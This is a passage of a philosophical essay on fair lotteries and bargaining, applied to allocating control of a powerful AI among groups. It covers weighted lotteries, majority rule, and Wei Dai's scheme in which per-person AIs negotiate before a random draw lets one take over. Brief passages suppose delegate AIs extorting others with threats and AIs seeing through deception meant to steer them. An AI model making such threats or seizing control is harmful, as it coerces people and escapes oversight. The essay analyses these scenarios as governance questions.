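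Iwao Hirose objected that similar reasoning could produce the opposite odds. Suppose the rescuer can save either A alone or B and C together. If the rescuer draws a name to decide who will die, and the rest of that person's group dies too, A has a ⅔ chance of surviving. Saunders avoids this by drawing the losers one at a time and stopping once the rescuer can save everyone who is left. If A's name comes out first, B and C survive. If B's comes out first, a second draw decides between A and C, and if C wins, the rescuer may as well save B too, since that makes A no worse off. A survives only if both other names come out before A's, which has probability ⅔ × ½ = ⅓. With one person against five, the one person's chance is 1/6 under the same method, because each of the six names is equally likely to be the last in the hat.

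So a proportional lottery can give six people equal influence on the decision, but Broome considers it unfair because it does not give them equal chances of survival. He thinks only a coin toss is fair, so he disagrees with Kamm, who considers three other procedures fair. But he also thinks the greater good of saving the five outweighs fairness here. Taurek agrees that tossing a coin is the way to treat the six equally, but denies that five survivors are a better result than one.

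### When groups share members

Sometimes a rescuer could save the same person as a member of more than one group. Vong (2020), in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries*, calls these overlap cases and argues that neither equal chances nor the existing weighted lotteries can handle them. Suppose the rescuer can save only one of four pairs: A and B, A and C, D and E, or D and F. A survives whenever B or C does, so A's chance is the sum of theirs. All six people can therefore have the same chance only if that chance is zero. Vong would give each pair a one-in-four chance, which gives A and D a one-in-two chance and everyone else a one-in-four chance.

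People who have to share an AI would overlap in this way if some of them could accept either of two programmes for it. Take ten people and three programmes. The first suits persons 1 to 5, the second suits persons 6 to 10, and the third suits persons 2 to 9. If each programme's chance is proportional to the number of people it suits, the chances are 5/18, 5/18 and 8/18. There is then a 10/18 chance (about 56 per cent) that the winning programme suits only five people, although another would have suited eight. This is a smaller version of a 1,000-person example that Vong used against a related lottery. Hausman shows in *Constrained Fairness in Distribution* (2022) that proportional chances give much the same result in Vong's example, where a group of 998 has slightly less than a 50 per cent chance.

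Vong's replacement has the forbidding name of "exclusive composition-sensitive lottery". It starts by giving each of the ten people a tenth of the total chance, which they then divide among their groups:

1. Someone with only one group gives it everything. Person 1 gives a full tenth to the first programme, and person 10 gives a full tenth to the second.
2. Someone with several groups looks in each for companions who are missing from at least one of the others. Person 2 belongs to the first and third groups. The first contains one such companion (person 1) and the third contains four (persons 6 to 9), so person 2 gives a fifth of a tenth to the first programme and four fifths of a tenth to the third.
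3. Persons 3 to 9 do the same, and the lottery adds up the contributions.

The third programme ends up with a chance of 8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 64 per cent, and the other two have 18 per cent each. This lowers the chances of persons 1 and 10 from about 28 to 18 per cent. With 1,000 people, the largest group's chance rises to more than 95 per cent, and the two people outside it have almost none.

Hausman doubts that one formula can settle how to balance equal treatment against the number of people who benefit. In the case of 1,000 people, he would simply give a lifesaving medicine to the group of 998. But if the good were seats at a presidential inauguration, treating everyone alike might matter more, and a coin toss between the two halves would do that.

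Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, found a different weakness in Vong's lottery, which fails the test he applied to an extended form of Timmermann's draw. In Vong's test case, a rescuer can save either half of a group of 1,000 people, or any two of them. The extended draw is slightly more likely to save two people than 500, which Vong considered deeply implausible. His own lottery saves only two people about a third of the time, but if the rescuer can save any three people instead of any two, it saves only three about 75 per cent of the time.

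This kind of result can occur without overlap. Tank and colleagues imagine 1,500 people, of whom 500 form one group and the rest form 500 separate pairs. Any lottery that gives everyone equal influence has a two-thirds chance of picking one of the pairs. In a draw for control of an AI, this may be more worrying than any puzzle about overlap, because if a third of the population agreed on an aim and everyone else belonged to factions of two, the AI would probably go to a faction of two.

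### Ninety against ten

Suppose a hundred people share the AI and form two blocs, one of ninety and one of ten, with incompatible aims for it. They could toss a fair coin between the blocs, hold a draw weighted 90:10, or let the majority decide. The weighted draw has the same odds as picking one person's ballot at random, a method known as proportional chances voting.

| Procedure | Chance of winning for each of the ninety | Chance of winning for each of the ten | Expected number of people on the winning side |
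|---|---|---|---|
| Even coin | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 90:10 draw | 90% | 10% | 82 |
| Majority rule | 100% | 0% | 90 |

The last column also gives the percentage chance of winning for someone who does not yet know which bloc they will be in. They have a 90 per cent chance of being in the larger bloc and a 10 per cent chance of being in the smaller one, so under the 90:10 draw their overall chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82 per cent.

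The draw equalises chances less well than the coin and puts fewer people on the winning side than majority rule, so it has to be defended as a compromise. Compared with majority rule, it puts eight fewer people on the winning side, on average, but gives each of the ten in the smaller bloc some chance of being there. The compromise is less attractive when the blocs are closer in size. At 60 against 40, a proportional draw puts an average of 52 people on the winning side, hardly more than the 50 with a coin, while majority rule puts 60 there.

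Near the end of his paper, Taurek discusses an example that is closer to a shared AI than the drug is, because it involves something that everyone owns. Volcanic eruptions threaten an island with many people at its north end and a handful at its south end, and the captain of the only rescue ship has to choose where to go first. Taurek accepts that the captain may well have a duty to sail north, but he thinks it would come from a policy that all the owners could have agreed to when they bought the ship. If nobody knew where they would be in an emergency, each of them would want the ship to save the larger number, since that gives everyone the best chance of being rescued. This is the reasoning in the last column of the table, where majority rule comes first.

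The agreement breaks down if the same few people always live in the south. They know the ship will never come to them first, so an equal investment buys them less than it buys their neighbours. With enough bargaining power, Taurek thinks, they might hold out for a more equal policy, lower payments, or compensating benefits elsewhere. A permanent bloc of ten is in the southerners' position. Its members already know what they want from the AI, and telling them they might have been born into the larger bloc gives them no chance of winning. Majority rule is much easier to defend, though, if the blocs form only after the hundred have agreed on a procedure.

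Broome's reason for saving the five also does not necessarily apply to control of the AI. It is plainly better for five people to live than for one, but whether it is better for the ninety to direct the AI depends on what they would do with it, including what they would do to the ten. If the ninety's aims are no worse than the ten's, and the losers would fare equally badly whichever group won, majority rule serves the greater good. If the ninety's aims are cruel, the same reasoning could favour giving control to the ten.

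### Splitting, merging and multiplying

Each of these procedures gives the blocs a reason to reorganise or change their size. An even draw with one ticket per party is the easiest to exploit. If the bloc of ten registers as nine parties with the same aim, it holds nine of the ten tickets, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of winning. The ninety would soon do the same, and each bloc's chance would then depend on how many parties it could invent.

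Head counts remove this incentive as long as nobody belongs to two groups. If the ninety split into two groups of 45 with the same aim, that aim still has a 90 per cent chance. When groups overlap, splitting can raise a group's chance. In an example from Hausman, the possible winners are Ann, Bill and Chuck together, or Chuck and Diane. If chances are proportional to size, the trio's chance is 3/5. Suppose two smaller groups are then added to the list, Ann with Bill and Bill with Chuck. Neither should ever win, because the trio contains both, so their chances pass to the trio. Its total rises to 7/9, although nobody's aims have changed and no one new has joined. Hausman notes that Vong's lottery has the same fault on a smaller scale, and that deleting such subgroups before calculating would fix it.

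Organisers of ticket lotteries face a related problem. *Lotteries for Shared Experiences* (2022) studies groups who want to attend an event together. It finds that a common system, in which each person may request several tickets without naming companions, can be arbitrarily unfair and inefficient because every member of a group can apply and win. Making people identify their group avoids this, but the organiser then has to know who belongs with whom. That would be harder to check for people who share a political aim than for people going to a concert together.

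Merging is less troubling. Suppose the ten are really two groups of five, each of which values its own aim at 1 and the other's at 0. Separately, each group has a 5 per cent chance of winning and an expected value of 0.05. If they merge behind a compromise that each values at 0.7, they have a 10 per cent chance, and each group's expected value rises to 0.07. Under a draw by head count, two groups of equal size gain from merging whenever each values the compromise more than half as much as its own aim. This gives people a reason to look for aims that others can accept. Majority rule gives a stronger reason to groups that could reach half the votes together, but it gives a group of ten little reason to look for allies among other small groups.

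The most serious problem for a draw by head count is that a bloc can raise its chance by adding members. If the smaller bloc adds m people who share its aim, its chance rises from 10 per cent to (10 + m)/(100 + m). Recruiting people by persuasion is legitimate, and raising children to share one's aims is slow. But *digital people*, meaning software minds with interests like ours, might be quick to create and copy, if they are possible at all. Adding 80 of them would bring the smaller bloc level with the larger one, and adding 800 would give it a 90 per cent chance. Majority rule is also vulnerable, since 81 newcomers would guarantee the smaller bloc victory. But the first 80 achieve nothing under majority rule, while each one improves the bloc's odds in a draw. The larger bloc could respond by copying its own members. If both blocs grew tenfold, the population would rise from 100 to 1,000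 and the odds would return to 90:10.

The organisers could fix the list of members before announcing the draw. This would stop people from creating new members to influence it, but it would also exclude anyone who comes into existence later, and those people may have just as much at stake. Counting all the copies of one person as a single member would remove the incentive to copy, but each copy would have only a fraction of a say, even after the copies had lived apart for years and come to disagree.

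Newcomers who arrive between the draw and the handover are a further problem. Vong holds that new claimants make the earlier draw void, and everyone must enter a new one. Suppose the ninety win and the ten then create a hundred supporters. A new draw by head count would give the losing side 110 chances in 200, or 55 per cent. Le Blevennec prefers Broome's suggestion that the first winner keeps the chances of those it defeated. The ninety would then have 100 chances in 200, and the newcomers the other 100. That is fairer to the winners, but creating people after the result still gives the losers' aim an even chance.

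### Losing a rescue and losing control

Taurek's argument depends on everyone in the rescue case standing to lose the same thing. None of the five would lose more than David, so Taurek sees no reason to prefer them. The losers of a draw for control of an AI go on living under the winner's decisions, and how much they lose depends on who wins. For example, the ninety might want to ban the ten's way of life, while the ten might only want the AI to leave them alone.

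Suppose that each of the ten would lose 1 if defeated, and each of the ninety 0.4. The total loss is 10 if the ninety win and 36 if the ten win, so someone who adds up losses still favours the ninety. Someone who compares people one at a time, as Taurek does, will notice that each of the ten has more than twice as much to lose as any of the ninety. If each of the ninety would lose only 0.1, their total loss is 9, and even the person who adds favours the ten. Weighting the lottery by head count gives the blocs 90:10 odds however much each person has to lose.

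The rescuer also cannot change how bad it is to lose, since whoever misses the drug dies. The hundred people could limit what the winner may do with the AI, which might protect the ten better than a one-in-ten chance of controlling it. They might also be able to share it. Saunders reserves lotteries for goods that people cannot share in any sense, and points out that two people with one parking space can use it on alternate days.

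## A proposal to pick one AI at random and let it take over

People who could share an AI may still have a use for a draw, because they need to know what will happen if they can't agree on how to share it. In January 2010 the programmer Wei Dai suggested a draw for this purpose on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He wanted to know how to program an AI to represent a whole group. The standard utilitarian answer is to average the members' utility functions, but this requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and there is no agreed way to construct one. Dai proposed something else:

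1. Build one AI for each person and give it that person's utility function.
2. Set a future date on which a random draw will pick one of the AIs to take over.
3. Let the AIs negotiate until then, and help them enforce their agreements if necessary.

Dai added in the discussion that a supervising process would govern the negotiations and release only the AI that won the draw.

He did not expect the result of the draw to matter. The draw sets the *disagreement point*, which is the outcome if negotiation fails and the baseline for measuring each party's gains. For a group of N people, the disagreement point is a set of N equally likely futures, each shaped by one person's values. The AIs look for a plan that they all prefer to the draw. If they find one and commit to it, whichever AI wins will carry it out. Any AI can refuse a plan, so nobody has to accept one that their AI considers worse than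 the draw.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call this starting point the "random dictator point". They ask how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true, and treat the theories as bargainers. The draw is one of several disagreement points they consider, and another is whatever would happen if the person did nothing.

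The AIs have to agree before the draw, while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes how, without early deals, one major power could pull ahead, when it would be too late to negotiate and the losers would end up with nothing.

### A bargain among three parties

Suppose A, B and C each have a favourite plan for the AI. Each plan is worth 30 to the party that favours it and 0 to the other two, so each party can expect ⅓ × 30 = 10 from the draw. There are also three compromise plans, and the parties must choose one of these if they make an agreement.

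| | A | B | C | Product of gains over the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| Even plan | 18 | 18 | 18 | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 |
| Plan favouring A and B | 20 | 20 | 14 | 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 |
| Plan favouring C | 16 | 16 | 21 | 6 × 6 × 11 = 396 |

All three parties prefer every compromise to the draw, so they need a way to choose among the compromises. Dai did not specify one, but the best-known method is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the plan with the largest product of gains. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions from which John Nash derived it in 1950:

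- Changing the scale of anyone's utilities makes no difference.
- No available alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that would have lost anyway changes nothing.

The even plan has the largest product, so the AIs agree on it, and everyone gets 18 instead of an expected 10.

The first condition deals with the problem that led Dai to his proposal. If we multiply all of A's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times as large, so the even plan still comes first. The AIs can therefore bargain without anyone deciding whether A's 18 is as good as B's 18.

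Sometimes the parties have nothing to agree on, and the draw has to take place. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe cases with and without an agreement, using a version of moral bargaining in which each theory holds a "lottery ticket". In one case, two theories disagree about whether to save giraffes or canaries from a flooding mine. A coin toss would give them expected values of 15 and 7.5, so they agree to save some of each, which gives them 16 and 8. In the other case, one theory favours pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two people, and the other forbids it. Neither has anything to offer the other, so the draw takes place. If the person deciding is 10 per cent confident in the theory that favours pushing the man, there is a 10 per cent chance that he is pushed. Parties with directly opposed aims for an AI would be in the same position.

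### Equal tickets and unequal bargaining power

Dai wrote that there was "little question that the scheme is fair", because everyone has equal bargaining power. But an equal chance in the draw doesn't guarantee equal bargaining power. Suppose that A and B value each other's favourite plans at 18 instead of 0. A and B can now each expect (30 + 18 + 0)/3 = 16 from the draw, while C can still expect only 10. The product of gains is 2 × 2 × 8 = 32 for the even plan, 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for the plan favouring A and B, and zero for the plan favouring C. The AIs therefore choose the plan favouring A and B, which gives C 14 instead of the 18 from the even plan.

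C's chance in the draw has not changed, and neither has the value of any compromise. C does worse only because A and B now have less to fear from losing to each other. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain, a party that stands to gain little from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position. When a commenter raised the point, Dai accepted that people's values might affect their bargaining power. We might still think this result fair, since C's aims are the least popular, but we would need a different argument from Dai's.

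Other commenters raised three objections. One was that people could exaggerate when programming their AIs. Someone who wants 6 units of something could program an AI to seek 12, then have it "concede" the extra 6 in return for something else. Under Nash's method, C would gain nothing by multiplying all its utilities by ten, but it could gain by misstating how the plans compare. If, in the original table, C builds an AI that values the even plan at 13 and the plan favouring A and B at 11, the products become 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 for the even plan and 10 × 10 × 1 = 100 for the plan favouring A and B, while the plan favouring C stays at 396. The AIs choose the plan favouring C, which is really worth 21 to C, while A and B drop to 16.

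Dai replied that this is a standard problem in bargaining theory, and that AIs will have to solve it anyway to negotiate with one another. I don't think this is enough, because C's AI can be completely honest with the other AIs about its utility function. C was dishonest earlier, when programming it. Reading people's values directly from their brains might help, but another comment pointed out that people could deliberately change their preferences beforehand. If all three parties exaggerated so much that no plan was acceptable to every AI, the draw would go ahead and each party would expect 10 instead of 18.

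Another objection concerned extortion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had warned that a delegate might threaten to adopt a terrible policy to gain leverage. Suppose C's AI threatens to do something worth −300 to both A and B if it wins the draw without an agreement, and that C would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. A and B each expect (30 + 0 − 300)/3 = −90 from the draw, so even C's favourite plan, which is worth 0 to them, is a gain of 90. The product of the three gains is 90 × 90 × 20 = 162,000 for that plan, compared with 108 × 108 × 8 = 93,312 for the even plan and 106 × 106 × 11 = 123,596 for the plan favouring C. If the AIs may agree on C's favourite plan, C gets everything it wanted just by making the threat.

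Dai suggested preventing this by giving each AI's utility function a lower limit equal to the value of the original draw. A's AI would then value the threatened outcome at 10, the same as the draw, and would have no reason to give in. But the limit works by making each AI indifferent to things its owner has good reason to fear, including ordinary defeats. If losing counts as 10 instead of 0, A's AI values the draw at (30 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 16.7. The even plan is still better at 18, but if it were worth only 16 to everyone, the AIs would choose the draw, although A, B and C would all be much better off with the even plan.

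The supervising process could instead forbid threats. Bostrom wanted a similar rule for the imaginary parliament described below, but had not fully specified it. A supervisor would have to tell a threat apart from a sincere wish to harm others, because Dai's scheme would entitle a person with such a wish to an AI that shared it.

A third commenter doubted that powerful people would accept the scheme, since it would take away the power and status they had worked for. Dai replied that his main idea was bargaining, not equal bargaining power, and that the group could distribute power differently if equality turned out to be impractical or immoral. Allowing unequal power makes the scheme easier to adopt but removes his reason for calling it fair. A party that expects to win control anyway has no reason to accept one chance in ten, and if the others raise its chance to match its existing power,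 the draw reproduces the inequality they started with.

### What Gibbard proved

Without negotiation, Dai's draw would be a random dictatorship, so nobody would have a reason to exaggerate. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which other rules have this property. He considered every rule that turns people's rankings of the options into a probability for each option. Two of his examples never reward a false ranking:

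- Put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and adopt its first choice.
- Put the names of the options in a hat, draw two, and decide between them by majority vote.

Gibbard proved that every such rule is a random mixture of simpler rules. In each simpler rule, either one voter has all the influence or only two fixed options can win. A rule with only two possible winners can force a choice between them even when everybody would prefer a third option. If we exclude rules that can do this, only random dictatorship remains when there are at least three options. Gibbard credits this result to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.

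Gibbard thought that any mixture of such rules was "grossly defective" as a way for a community to make decisions, and that the theorem showed how much we have to give up to ensure that no one loses by being honest.

Drawing a ballot at random can give every voter a worse expected result than a compromise would. Suppose one of three voters wants plan X, the other two want plan Z, and all three rank plan Y second. X then has a probability of ⅓ and Z a probability of ⅔. If each voter values their favourite plan at 1 and their least favourite at 0, the first voter can expect ⅓ and the others ⅔. But Y might be worth 0.4 to the first voter and 0.7 to the others, and then all three would prefer the certainty of Y to the draw. Gibbard also proved in the paper that, with at least three options, the only rule that never rewards a false ranking and never misses an improvement like this is an ordinary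 dictatorship, in which the same person always decides.

Dai's scheme faces the same trade-off. If A, B and C go straight to the draw, they can safely tell the truth, but each expects 10 when all of them could have had 18. If their AIs bargain first, they can reach the even plan, but C then has a reason to lie. Letting people submit utility functions instead of rankings probably doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard discusses a related result by the economist Richard Zeckhauser that is not limited to rankings.

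Gibbard's theorem also assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options. That is unrealistic for an AI with many tasks, because most parties won't care about all of them, and the winner's first choice will leave a lot undecided. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no way of extending random dictatorship to such cases is both efficient and safe from manipulation, even by a much weaker standard. If there are only two plans, ordinary majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie, so honesty is no reason to prefer a draw.

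### Turning votes into chances

The idea of bargaining before a draw also appears in work on moral uncertainty. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. The delegates negotiate, and then each casts one vote. Newberry and Ord suggest proportional chances voting, the random draw of one ballot mentioned in the last section. They avoid the name "random dictator" because a delegate may have agreed to vote for a compromise.

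Proportional chances voting gives small minorities bargaining power because every vote changes the probabilities. Suppose 95 delegates favour one option and five favour another, and each group values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. The 95 could ignore the five under majority rule, but here they can expect only 0.95, so they would do better to agree on a compromise worth 0.97 to them. If the compromise is worth 0.4 to the five, the five gain even more, since voting for their favourite gives them an expected value of only 0.05.

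Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her parliament has 100 delegates:

- Forty care only about human welfare and want the pie.
- Thirty also care about vertebrates, but not clams, and want the linguine.
- Ten care about all animals and accept only the curry.
- Twenty forbid pork and accept either of the other dishes.

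In a simple vote on which dishes are permissible, the linguine would win with 50 votes. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably agree on the curry, because nobody objects to it strongly. Their judgement is informal, because they do not specify how strong each preference is or which bargaining solution the delegates use.

If the delegates don't reach a compromise, an option that almost nobody wanted can win. Newberry and Ord admit that the method's attractions before the draw may then look less compelling. Dai's scheme has the same weakness, and under it the unpopular winner takes over everything.

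### Bargaining over a lottery that nobody will hold

Newberry and Ord's remedy is to have the delegates negotiate and vote as if there will be a proportional lottery, and then adopt the option with the most votes. Bostrom (2009) had already described this device in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about his work with Ord. It keeps the incentive to compromise without leaving the decision to chance. Since the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they never find out. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that members of a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time.

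I don't think a lottery that nobody intends to hold can be fair to real people, at least not by giving them chances. In the example with 95 people and five, suppose everyone knows that the most votes will win. The 95 then have no reason to accept 0.97 when they can have 1, so the compromise fails. If the organisers keep the rule secret, the compromise holds, but only because they have tricked the 95 into accepting less to avoid a risk that did not exist. If the two sides fail to agree, the five have been misled, because they believed they had a 5 per cent chance when they were certain to lose. They do not even get Broome's surrogate satisfaction, which requires a real chance.

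Dai's draw is different because it would take place if the negotiations failed. Each of the three parties above has a one-in-three chance, which it may never use but gives up only for something its AI considers better. The test, as with the mother's coin toss, is whether the person in charge would honour the result, and Dai's scheme can pass it even if the draw is never held.

The parties might knowingly agree to deceive their AIs instead of each other. A small minority could prefer this to majority rule, since its AI would win concessions that the minority could not win in an open vote. But the minority would still have no chance if the AIs failed to agree, and AIs capable of taking over the world would probably realize they were being deceived.

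Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a related rule for moral uncertainty that involves no actual draw. The theories are treated as bargaining as if the draw were real, but if this does not produce a single course of action, the person does whatever the draw would most likely have selected. In the trolley case, this means not pushing the man. They leave open whether this rule is better than a real draw, and report that one of the three finds randomising in such cases plausible while another finds it "wildly unattractive". When one person is deciding between moral theories, the rule without a draw seems better to me, because no actual person loses a chance. But if a group used the rule and its members knew how it worked, a majority could refuse every compromise and still be certain of winning.

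A real draw also gives a minority some protection against being shut out permanently. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, mentions two workshops that considered an AI whose values come from several groups. If such an AI designs a more powerful successor, the groups with most of the votes might agree to build one that represents only them. No voting system considered at the workshops reliably prevented this. One participant thought a lottery could help because each group would have a reason to rule out such proposals before knowing whom they would benefit, though a group that expected to act first might refuse. Under Dai's scheme, A and B can agree that whichever of them wins will ignore C, but they can't take away C's one-in-three chance of winning.

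## A certain say over one life or a one-in-ten chance of ruling ten: equal chances against equal shares

A real chance of control gives a minority some protection, but a guaranteed share may be worth much more to it. Bostrom and colleagues think most individuals would likewise prefer certain power over their own life to a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives. The expected number of lives is one either way, but the researchers think power has diminishing marginal utility, meaning each extra unit is worth less to a person than the last.

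They cite no survey, but the example is persuasive, partly for a reason their explanation leaves out. People who lose the gamble lose the power to decide where they live or whom they marry. Offered a choice between certain power over one stranger and a 10 per cent chance of power over ten strangers, many people would probably want neither. The preference may therefore reflect the special value of running one's own life as much as a general decline in the value of power as people gain more of it.

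Either explanation breaks the tie between the draw and the split, which depended on a tenth of control being worth a tenth as much as all of it. Suppose a share x of control is worth √x to each of the ten parties. Full control is then worth 1 and a tenth is worth about 0.32, while the draw is worth only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Every party prefers the split beforehand, so the split is better by ex ante Pareto even if nobody minds inequality. Even if dividing the AI's work destroyed 90 per cent of its value, each party would have the equivalent of a 0.01 share, worth √0.01 = 0.1, the same as the draw.

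Equal shares can also accommodate any parties that like risk. Two such parties could toss a coin for their combined fifth of control while the other eight kept their tenths. Turning a lottery into equal shares is harder. Parties that dislike risk could agree before the draw that the winner will share control, but the winner could break the agreement unless something prevented it.

### New winners and the same inequality

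Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two kinds of random reshuffle. In one, everyone draws another person's position from an urn, regardless of what they had before. This changes who is rich and who is poor but leaves the gap between them the same. The other works like an ordinary lottery, in which people with more tickets can expect to win more. If people have tickets in proportion to their wealth, everyone's expected wealth stays the same.

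A draw for sole control could make the gap much wider, because it could create a position more powerful than any that exists now. Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that no country currently earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. If countries drew lots for one another's economies, even the luckiest would get no more than a quarter, whereas the winner of a draw for a sufficiently powerful AI could get everything.

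People who dislike risk normally protect themselves by spreading their investments. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this would be enough if AI caused very rapid change or if governments stopped enforcing contracts and property rights. Spreading investments would not protect people against a winner who could overrule every other owner.

### A lottery ticket for the girl in Azerbaijan

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligent AI might kill everyone, the people who build it expose her to that risk without asking her. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that fairness entitles her to a commensurate part of the benefits if things go well. Under their more general *Risk Compensation Principle*, policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially when nobody could fully compensate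 them for the harm itself, as when it kills them.

A lottery ticket would give the girl a chance of benefit in return for a chance of harm, but the chance of benefit is far too small to compensate her. Suppose the project gives her a 1 per cent risk of death, and each of about 8 billion people holds one ticket. For the ticket to make up for the risk, winning would have to be worth 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million times as much to her as staying alive. If power has diminishing value, it is hard to believe that anything she could do with the AI would be worth that much.

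Giving the tickets to ten large parties would not help her much. The party that included her country would have one chance in ten of winning, but its leaders would decide what she received if it won. If another party won, she might get nothing. The draw would expose her to a second risk she had not chosen, because the winner could do what it liked with her village and might leave her worse off than before.

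Bostrom and colleagues warn against applying the principle too strictly. If innovators had to pay for the risks they impose on others but got no credit for the benefits, they would have too little reason to do useful work. A cheap cancer treatment that reached the girl's village would presumably count towards what she is owed. But Bostrom and colleagues want everyone alive during the transition to get some share of the benefit, which a losing ticket does not provide.

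### Which parts of control can be shared

Broome accepts a chance of a good as a substitute for the good only when the claimants cannot share it. We can extend this to cases where sharing is possible but would destroy so much value that each party's share would be worth less to it than a fair chance of the whole. To justify drawing lots for control of an AI, the parties would have to show that one of these conditions holds separately for each power that control includes, because many of those powers are easy to divide.

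| Part of control | Can the parties share it? | How they might do so |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes | Equal budgets |
| Income | Yes | Equal payments |
| Territory | Mostly, though some places are worth more | Borders, with compensation for worse land |
| Authority over one's own life | Yes, since each person can have their own | Rights that no other party can override |
| A veto | Not in fractions, but each party can have one | Vetoes limited to certain decisions |
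| A single overriding goal | Only by agreeing on what it is | A compromise goal |
| Military supremacy | Not between rivals | Joint command |

A veto cannot be divided, but each of the ten parties could hold one, at the risk of deadlock. If each party independently objects to one proposal in ten, the probability that nobody objects is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so nearly two thirds of proposals would fail. Vetoes that covered only a party's own territory, or only the most dangerous uses of the AI, would block far fewer proposals.

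An overriding goal seems harder to share. *The Future is for Everyone*, a manifesto by Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, argues that any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', and so could not be benevolent to everyone. He proposes giving each person an AI. But parties with different values can sometimes agree on a goal that one AI could pursue for all of them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) imagines one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. They might agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. In another example, most people want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much well-being as possible anywhere. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, both get almost everything they want.

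Military supremacy is the clearest case of something rivals cannot share, because two of them cannot each be stronger than the other. Bostrom and colleagues think that AI could make it cheap to build weapons capable of destroying humanity. Preventing this might require a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. But the ten parties could run that agency together and require, say, seven votes for any use of force.

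The agency also would not have to control everything else people do with AI. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* proposes letting everyone use AI through a central system that restricts dangerous uses. People could ask superhuman AI researchers to develop new drugs, for example, but the system would block requests for help with bioweapons. The need for a monopoly on the most destructive weapons is therefore a weak reason to draw lots for control of the whole AI. A draw may still be reasonable for the occasional decision that has no acceptable compromise, such as whether to allow a rival AI to exist.

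### A floor for everyone and a draw for the rest

The parties could also guarantee everyone some control and draw lots only for the remainder. If each of the ten gets a guaranteed share f, the winner has f + (1 − 10f) and the others have f. Every party's expected share is still one tenth.

The table shows what different floors are worth to two kinds of party. A cautious party values a share x at √x, as before. An ambitious party has a project worth 1 if the party has at least half of the control and nothing otherwise.

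| Floor for each party | Winner's share | Each loser's share | Value to a cautious party | Value to an ambitious party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 91% | 1% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 55% | 5% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 10% (no draw) | 10% | 10% | 0.32 | 0 |

A floor of 1 per cent gives cautious parties about 40 per cent of what they would gain from a fully equal split, because the first bit of control is worth the most to them. Ambitious parties lose nothing until the floor rises above about 5.6 per cent, because only then would the winner have less than half. In a mixed group of ten, a floor of 5 per cent is therefore much better than a pure draw for the cautious parties and just as good for the ambitious ones. But a party that needed more than 55 per cent of control would object, because winning the draw would not give it enough.

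These figures measure control as if it were money, which can be misleading. A party with 1 per cent of the votes has no say if another has 91 per cent. The floor should therefore consist of things that the winner cannot override by vote or take away, such as territory, a computing budget and authority over one's own life. Control as defined at the start includes the power to overrule everyone, so the parties would have to keep that power out of the draw. They could write the floor into the AI's instructions beforehand and require everyone's consent to change it. Otherwise the losers would keep their floor only as long as the winner let them, which is a form of domination.

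A guaranteed minimum income could take a much smaller share of total output and still make a great difference. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, 5 per cent of output would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. The winner of a draw could then have the other 95 per cent. They argue that in such a rich world it might not matter much whether the richest gave away 1 per cent or 10 per cent, as long as they gave something. They call this minimal generosity *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

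They suggest two ways to secure the floor: many actors could each have some influence, or one extremely powerful actor could be at least slightly generous. Drawing lots for everything makes the second depend on who wins. If nine of the ten parties would provide the floor and one would give nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that the losers get nothing. If all ten share control, the nine can provide the floor from their own shares.

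### Aims that are worth little by halves

The best argument for drawing lots is that some aims lose most of their value when a party only partly achieves them. Forethought's essay on compromise describes Annie and Bob, who both care about spiritual worship but disagree about which deity to worship. Nobody can devote the same worship to both deities, so Annie and Bob have little to offer each other. Although they seem to have more in common with each other, each would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

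Whether Annie and Bob should toss a coin depends on what they want. If Annie wants as much worship of her deity as possible, half the world's resources give her half of what she wants, and the split is as good as the toss. If she wants everybody to worship her deity, half the world's resources give her nothing. If Bob is equally uncompromising, the split is worth 0 to each of them and the toss is worth ½. Insisting on equal shares would then be like destroying the kidney so that neither patient gets it. A worldwide ban on a technology, or a plan to leave all of space untouched, could be all-or-nothing in the same way.

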